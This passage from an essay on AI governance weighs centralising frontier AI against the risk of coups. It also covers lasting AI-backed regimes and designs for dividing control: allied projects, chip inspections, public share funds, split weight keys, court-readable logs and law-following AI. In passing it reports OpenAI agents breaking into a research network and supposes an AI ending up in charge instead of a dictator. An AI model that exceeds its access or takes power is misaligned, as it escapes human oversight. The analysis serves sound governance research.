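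Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good because of the danger from concentrated power, but they stress how uncertain they are. They might change their minds if they thought AI takeover was more likely. They put that risk below 10%, far lower than Christiano's roughly even odds without a slowdown.

Whether a merger is worthwhile depends on how large the risk of AI takeover is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would remove a tenth of that risk but add 3 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes would be equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10%, the merger removes only 1 point and does more harm than good. If the risk is 50%, it removes 5 points and is worthwhile. Someone with Christiano's fears could therefore favour a single project, but only if it would make AI safer, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt. Even *AI centralization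 and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided set of worries about a single leading project, grants that several developers may find it harder to coordinate on safety.

Hadshar and Davidson also argue that a single project is not inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law discourages monopolies, and governments can get what their armed forces need through contracts.

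Supporters of a merger often reply that a divided industry cannot beat a centralised rival. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues instead that the United States can beat China at the frontier but never at centralisation. In that view, a democracy that centralises gives up its variety, which an authoritarian rival cannot copy without losing control. This is a good point, but it exaggerates the contrast between the two countries, since China's leading models also come from several competing companies.

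### People without a vote

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its order was aimed at everyone living outside the United States. They make up more than nine in ten of the world's people, and they could not vote against the US government in response.

People outside the United States have little say over the US government or American AI companies. They do have some influence over the companies, because American developers want foreign customers and a European regulator can fine a company that sells to Europeans. If the US government owned the company, its foreign customers would matter less, and foreign regulators could do little against such a powerful government.

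In September 2026 Italy's Five Star Movement called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from Big Tech's excessive power. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party confused public ownership with national independence, because private Italian or European companies could also keep data under Italian control. Neither state-run AI nor these private companies would give Italians a say over a frontier model built in the United States, whether a company or the US government owned it.

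British rule in India is an uncomfortable precedent for a state takeover. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a private business, had conquered much of India with an army larger than Britain's own. The British state took over the company's territories in 1858, after a major rebellion. This gave British voters more control over the government of India, but Indians still could not remove their rulers.

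Belfield claims in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a project run by the United States and its allies would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. Allied governments would have some influence, and perhaps a chance to object if an American president misused the technology. People in countries outside the alliance would still have no say, and they might have the most to fear from the project.

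### How governments have used AI so far

Nobody has yet carried out a coup in which AI replaced the soldiers or officials. The evidence about hidden loyalties comes from experiments, and the arguments about loyal armies concern machines that do not exist yet. But governments already use AI for surveillance.

East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people, or roughly one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. It claims that AI extends the reach of authoritarian government and makes it harder to see who is responsible, but not that AI creates such government. One of its examples, China's social credit system, is weaker than it sounds, because the system is a patchwork of blacklists and records and does not give every citizen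 a single national score.

Better evidence comes from a study of Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They reported in 2023 that officials bought more of the technology after local unrest, and that places which had bought more then had less unrest. The companies that won these contracts later developed more new products, so repression and innovation supported each other. The study covers one country and one technology, and police still had to make the arrests. It shows AI helping an existing regime keep order, but it doesn't show that AI could let one person rule alone.

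### Could a regime become permanent?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could make undemocratic regimes more stable and, in the extreme, give almost all the world's power to one country, company or person. A country might make a temporary lead last by claiming new sources of power first or by shaping international rules in its favour.

The political scientist Milan Svolik found that, of the authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds were removed by insiders in coups and only about a tenth by popular uprisings. The main threat to a dictator is therefore his own generals and ministers, and loyal AI could reduce that threat by doing their jobs. Many of those coups only replaced one dictator with another, but because of them, no ruler was secure.

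AI might also solve the problem of succession. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that a regime could use AI to carry out its founder's wishes long after the founder's death. Unlike human heirs, AI systems do not age, and a regime could keep many copies and compare them to correct errors.

But AI could make a regime much more stable without making it permanent. Suppose a regime has a 4% chance of falling each year, so that it lasts 25 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.4%, the average would rise to 250 years, which would be terrible for the people living under it. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only about 2%. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to stay below 0.07% through wars, disasters and changes in technology.

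*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people through threats, but they cannot imprison an AI agent, and an agent's apparent loyalty is not loyalty in any human sense. They also rely on economic growth to keep people content, and AI may make many people's work worthless. The argument about control is plausible, given that OpenAI's own agents broke into its research network in July 2026. The argument about growth is less convincing, because a ruler who no longer needs workers or soldiers may not need to keep people content.

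A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it completely, and by then has pushed aside the people who could have kept it under control. An attempt at dictatorship might therefore end with the AI in charge instead of the dictator. Aguirre similarly expects AGI to absorb power instead of granting it to the government or company that builds it.

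*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power does not by itself prove that people would lose their influence for good. Anyone who claims they would has to explain why every means of correction would fail. It is easy to see how elections, strikes and palace coups might fail against a regime with loyal AI, but harder to see how the regime would get rid of foreign rivals with nuclear weapons and frontier AI of their own, unless it first gained a decisive strategic advantage over all of them.

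## Can public authority grow without a single controller?

Several proposals would give public bodies more authority over frontier AI without putting one president or project director in command. They divide that authority among allied governments, inspectors, shareholders or an independent fund. How well this works depends on who holds the model weights, who can order the model's use and who can stop that use.

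| Design | Who holds the weights | Who can order a use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US-led project with allies | The project, in US data centres | The US government | The US government; allies can object or leave |
| International inspectors | The company or state that trained the model | The same company or state | National regulators; other countries can cut off chips |
| A company with shareholders worldwide | The company, partly abroad | Its managers | Its board and the host government |
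| A public fund with half the votes | Each company | Its managers | The fund, by blocking decisions, and regulators |
| A public fund without votes | Each company | Its managers | Regulators |

### A project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train frontier models together. He compares this to the F-35 programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States leads and gets the most advanced capabilities first. The partners would start with one shared computing cluster and one training run. If that went well, they would pay for larger ones, and chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project.

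Belfield ranks this project against the alternatives on seven criteria, with 1 as the best score.

| Criterion | Meaning | Companies | One nation | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair and share its benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot easily steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys a model until tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
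| Non-adversarial | It avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Its controllers are unlikely to use it against other people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks add up to 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the others. But the rankings are one researcher's judgements and do not show how large the differences are. The allied project's five first places also matter little if governments cannot set it up.

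Belfield argues that an American leader could not easily misuse a project whose partners knew when each training run would start and how much compute it would use. But American security agencies would guard the data centres, and he expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its allies. The allies' main leverage would be the threat to take their chip industries to a rival project. Belfield doubts that this threat is very credible, since Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection against China.

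American promises to partners have failed before. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb without British consent. Congress cut Britain off from most nuclear information in 1946, and Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air defences, although Turkish companies were making parts for the plane. Including allies in an AI project would probably make it harder to misuse in secret, but they could do little if an American president decided to ignore them.

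### Inspectors on the nuclear model

Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set safety standards, check that companies and countries followed them, and help more countries benefit from AI, but it would not own or run any models. Countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would refuse to export large numbers of the newest chips to any country that failed the agency's inspections. This restriction could work quickly, because a developer that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind.

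Inspectors could do much of their work remotely. They might send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run would return the solution too late. The inspectors would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was computing. If a company secretly used 5% of its registered chips for such a run, a random check of 60 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one of them.

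The calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about. The IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s and missed a large secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Belfield answers critics of the nuclear comparison by arguing that frontier training needs enormous amounts of electricity and equipment, which are hard to hide. That argument would be weaker if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on far fewer chips.

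A bigger difficulty is that nuclear inspections mostly apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily open some civilian sites to inspectors, but inspectors cannot make them give up their weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers themselves. Belfield thinks it would probably begin with American allies and without China, so the United States would accept limits that its main rival did not. Setting up the agency could also take years. The IAEA began work in 1957 but did not agree on its model for full inspections until the early 1970s.

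### A company that the world can buy into

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AI development in one or more companies and selling their shares around the world. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could also buy shares, up to perhaps 20% per country. The host government could still block dangerous models and vet staff, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. The companies would keep some of their data centres and model weights abroad, where the host government could not easily seize them.

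Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's ownership of shares. Both distributions are extremely unequal, but foreigners would at least have some stake in the company.

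A few shareholders can hold much of the control even when shares are widely held. Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, though he says the numbers are only for illustration. If 98% of shares had one vote, 1.9% had ten and 0.1% had 1,000, the owners of the 0.1% would have 46% of all votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely as well as profits, but he would let founders hold the most powerful shares.

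The host government's promises are also hard to enforce. One Congress cannot stop a later one from changing the law, although breaking a promise can be expensive. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after a new law broke agreements that regulators had made with savings banks. Shares would not guarantee foreigners access to the models either, as the June restrictions on Anthropic showed. Keeping weights abroad would make them harder for Washington to seize but possibly easier for spies to steal.

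Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors a project that governments own jointly. It draws on Intelsat, the consortium that built a worldwide satellite network from the 1960s. Intelsat's members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and each country also had one vote in a separate assembly. Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI and to prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. These aims conflict to some extent, because anyone who captured the project would face no competitor.

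### Half the shares for the public

Sanders's bill would spread the benefits of AI among Americans rather than foreign investors. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would give half its shares to a public fund. Those with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay out 5% of that each year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American.

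A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and there would be one seat each for an expert on labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for the government to have as many seats on each company's board as the other owners.

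With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but not pass one alone, so a vote against a dangerous release would be easier to win than a vote to order one. But four commissioners from the same party could decide how to vote half the shares in every large American AI company, which comes close to a single controller. The president might also be able to remove commissioners. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two independent labour boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

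The annual payment could gradually weaken the public's control. Most frontier developers pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payment. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% over ten years.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Its prospects have improved a little since Democrats won control of Congress in November. The podcast host Rob Wiblin estimates that they have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

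### Shares that companies offer voluntarily

The Trump administration has discussed much smaller stakes. Sam Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025, and the talks in 2026 centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026) reported that such a stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, and that the plan might need an act of Congress. Anthropic had held no such talks by July, a source told Reuters.

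By June the White House had not explained how large a stake it wanted or how it would use its voting rights. Officials disagreed about where the money should go. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the shares to fund Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children.

The administration already owns stakes in many other companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress did not approve this programme, and Democrats are likely to investigate it in 2027. An analyst quoted in Mint complained that the portfolio has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer.

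Some of these deals may not be fully voluntary. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the proposed AI stakes as a payment to Trump to avoid attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* presents them as possible protection against regulation for OpenAI. Both could be true, since a company may give away shares under pressure and then expect something in return.

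### Owner, customer and regulator

A government that owns shares in an AI company has reasons to want the company's value to rise, but as a regulator it must sometimes do things that lower that value. Suppose officials are deciding whether to delay a dangerous model, and the delay would cut the value of an $852 billion company by 10%. A government fund with 5% of the shares would lose about $4.3 billion, and one with 50% would lose $42.6 billion. Officials might approve the model to avoid the loss.

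The government is also a customer. The Pentagon wants low prices and few restrictions, while shareholders want high profits and perhaps a reputation for safety that attracts other buyers. An agency might favour a company the state partly owns over a better competitor, or threaten an investigation to win a shareholder vote. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that the government also taxes, sues and prosecutes these companies.

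The government already has this financial conflict without owning shares, because the federal corporate tax gives it 21% of a profitable company's taxable income. But the tax applies to every company, while a stake in OpenAI would give officials a reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic. Voting rights would make this worse by giving officials a way to act on that preference.

Kalash would therefore make any public stake passive. His proposed separate fund would have capped or suspended votes, and would either take no board seats or give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial duty. The government would promise not to bail companies out or shield them from competition or liability law. In return for public support, a company might have to keep essential public services running if it failed, and deposit its safety documents with an outside party.

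A passive fund would reduce the conflict but would not give the public any say over frontier AI. Citizens would share the profits, while authority over dangerous models would still have to come from regulators. A later government might also restore the fund's votes, especially in a crisis, since that would be easier than buying the shares.

### Permission from Congress

If the United States built a state programme, Congress could limit it from the start. A law could name the agencies allowed to use the models, forbid certain uses and fund the programme for only a year or two. The expiry date would matter because, without one, a president who wanted to keep the programme could veto its repeal, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House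 failed to override him. With an expiry date, a majority in either chamber could end the programme by refusing to renew it.

Congress may be least careful in a crisis, when its decisions matter most. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it authorised the president to use force against those responsible. Presidents relied on that short text for more than two decades, including against groups that did not exist in 2001. Wiblin expects a similar moment after a shocking AI incident, with an angry public and many legislators who know little about AI. He wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. Congress has also renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times, which suggests that expiry dates can become a formality.

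### Evaluators inside the project

Outside experts working inside a project can notice things that its managers would rather not report. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees', as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators*. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

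A state programme could copy these arrangements and give them legal force. Congress could require the evaluators' approval before each major training run, or have them report directly to its committees. Without such a law, the evaluators could only warn people. Even with one, they would not hold the weights or order any use of a model.

In a November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to take much of the conclusion on trust. Anthropic said the redacted evidence could help other developers speed up.

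Secrecy would be a bigger problem in a state programme because the evaluators would need security clearances. The executive branch grants these, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have rarely second-guessed its decisions to refuse or revoke them. A president could therefore remove a troublesome evaluator without formally changing the rules. Congress could make this harder by requiring the project to halt whenever an evaluator's post was empty.

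### Splitting the keys

A project can use cryptography to divide control of a model's weights. It can encrypt the weights and split the key among *n* holders, so that any *k* of them can unlock the model together but a smaller group learns nothing about the key. The holders might include the president's office, congressional leaders, a court and an outside evaluator.

If *k* of *n* holders must agree before the model can be used, someone who wanted to misuse it would need to win over *k* of them, and *n* − *k* + 1 could freeze it by refusing. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making the model harder to misuse makes it easier to freeze. With five holders and a threshold of three, it takes three people to misuse the model and three to freeze it. If all five must agree, misuse requires all five, but a single holder can freeze a model that hospitals or the army may depend on.

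Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for foreign governments. Each would regularly send a signed message to American data centres, which would stop working if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could together halt the data centres. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it.

But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever guards the data centre might be able to copy them then or tamper with the chips. Preventing this would require locks in the hardware, which engineers would need time to develop. Splitting the keys also wouldn't divide the decision unless the holders had a legal right to refuse. The United States, for example, requires at least two people to carry out a nuclear launch, but the president alone can order one.

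### Logs that courts can read

A project could record every order officials gave its models and every change they made to the weights. If a court kept a copy, officials could not quietly delete evidence of an illegal order. Logs can expose abuses even in secret programmes. In 2023 the US government released an opinion of the secret surveillance court which found that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign intelligence database about 278,000 times. Some searches were for information on protesters and crime victims.

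This would work better against repeated abuses than against a coup, which might be over before a judge began reviewing the case. A court could reduce the delay by receiving automatic alerts about certain orders, such as a request to remove a model's refusals. The records would also have to survive accidents like the server repair that wiped the agents' notes at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident.

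The government could try to keep the logs out of court by claiming they contained state secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a fatal bomber crash from the victims' widows. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment on board. A law that created the logs would therefore need to let judges read them in full, even if the public could not.

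### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Soldiers have a duty to disobey orders that are clearly illegal. After American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders. The courts rejected this defence because a person of ordinary understanding would have known that such an order was illegal. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders too, especially agents that work for the government.

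The difficult part is deciding what is lawful. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods were legal, and the department later withdrew the advice. An AI that deferred to official legal opinions would have helped with the interrogations. But an AI that relied on its own reading of the law would sometimes overrule elected officials, which would give whoever trained it a great deal of power.

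Mistakes would also create pressure to weaken the refusals. If officials gave the models a million lawful orders a day and the models wrongly refused one in a thousand, 1,000 lawful orders would fail every day. The armed forces would soon demand an override, and a leader planning a coup could use it.

Giving an AI model a short list of forbidden acts would cause fewer mistakes than giving it a general duty to obey the law. The list might include arresting legislators for their votes, changing election results and taking orders from a president whose term had ended. The model would refuse any order that violated the list and report it to a court, but it would not sabotage anything or act against the government on its own. Since anyone with full control of the weights could train the refusals away, retraining would also need approval from several key holders.
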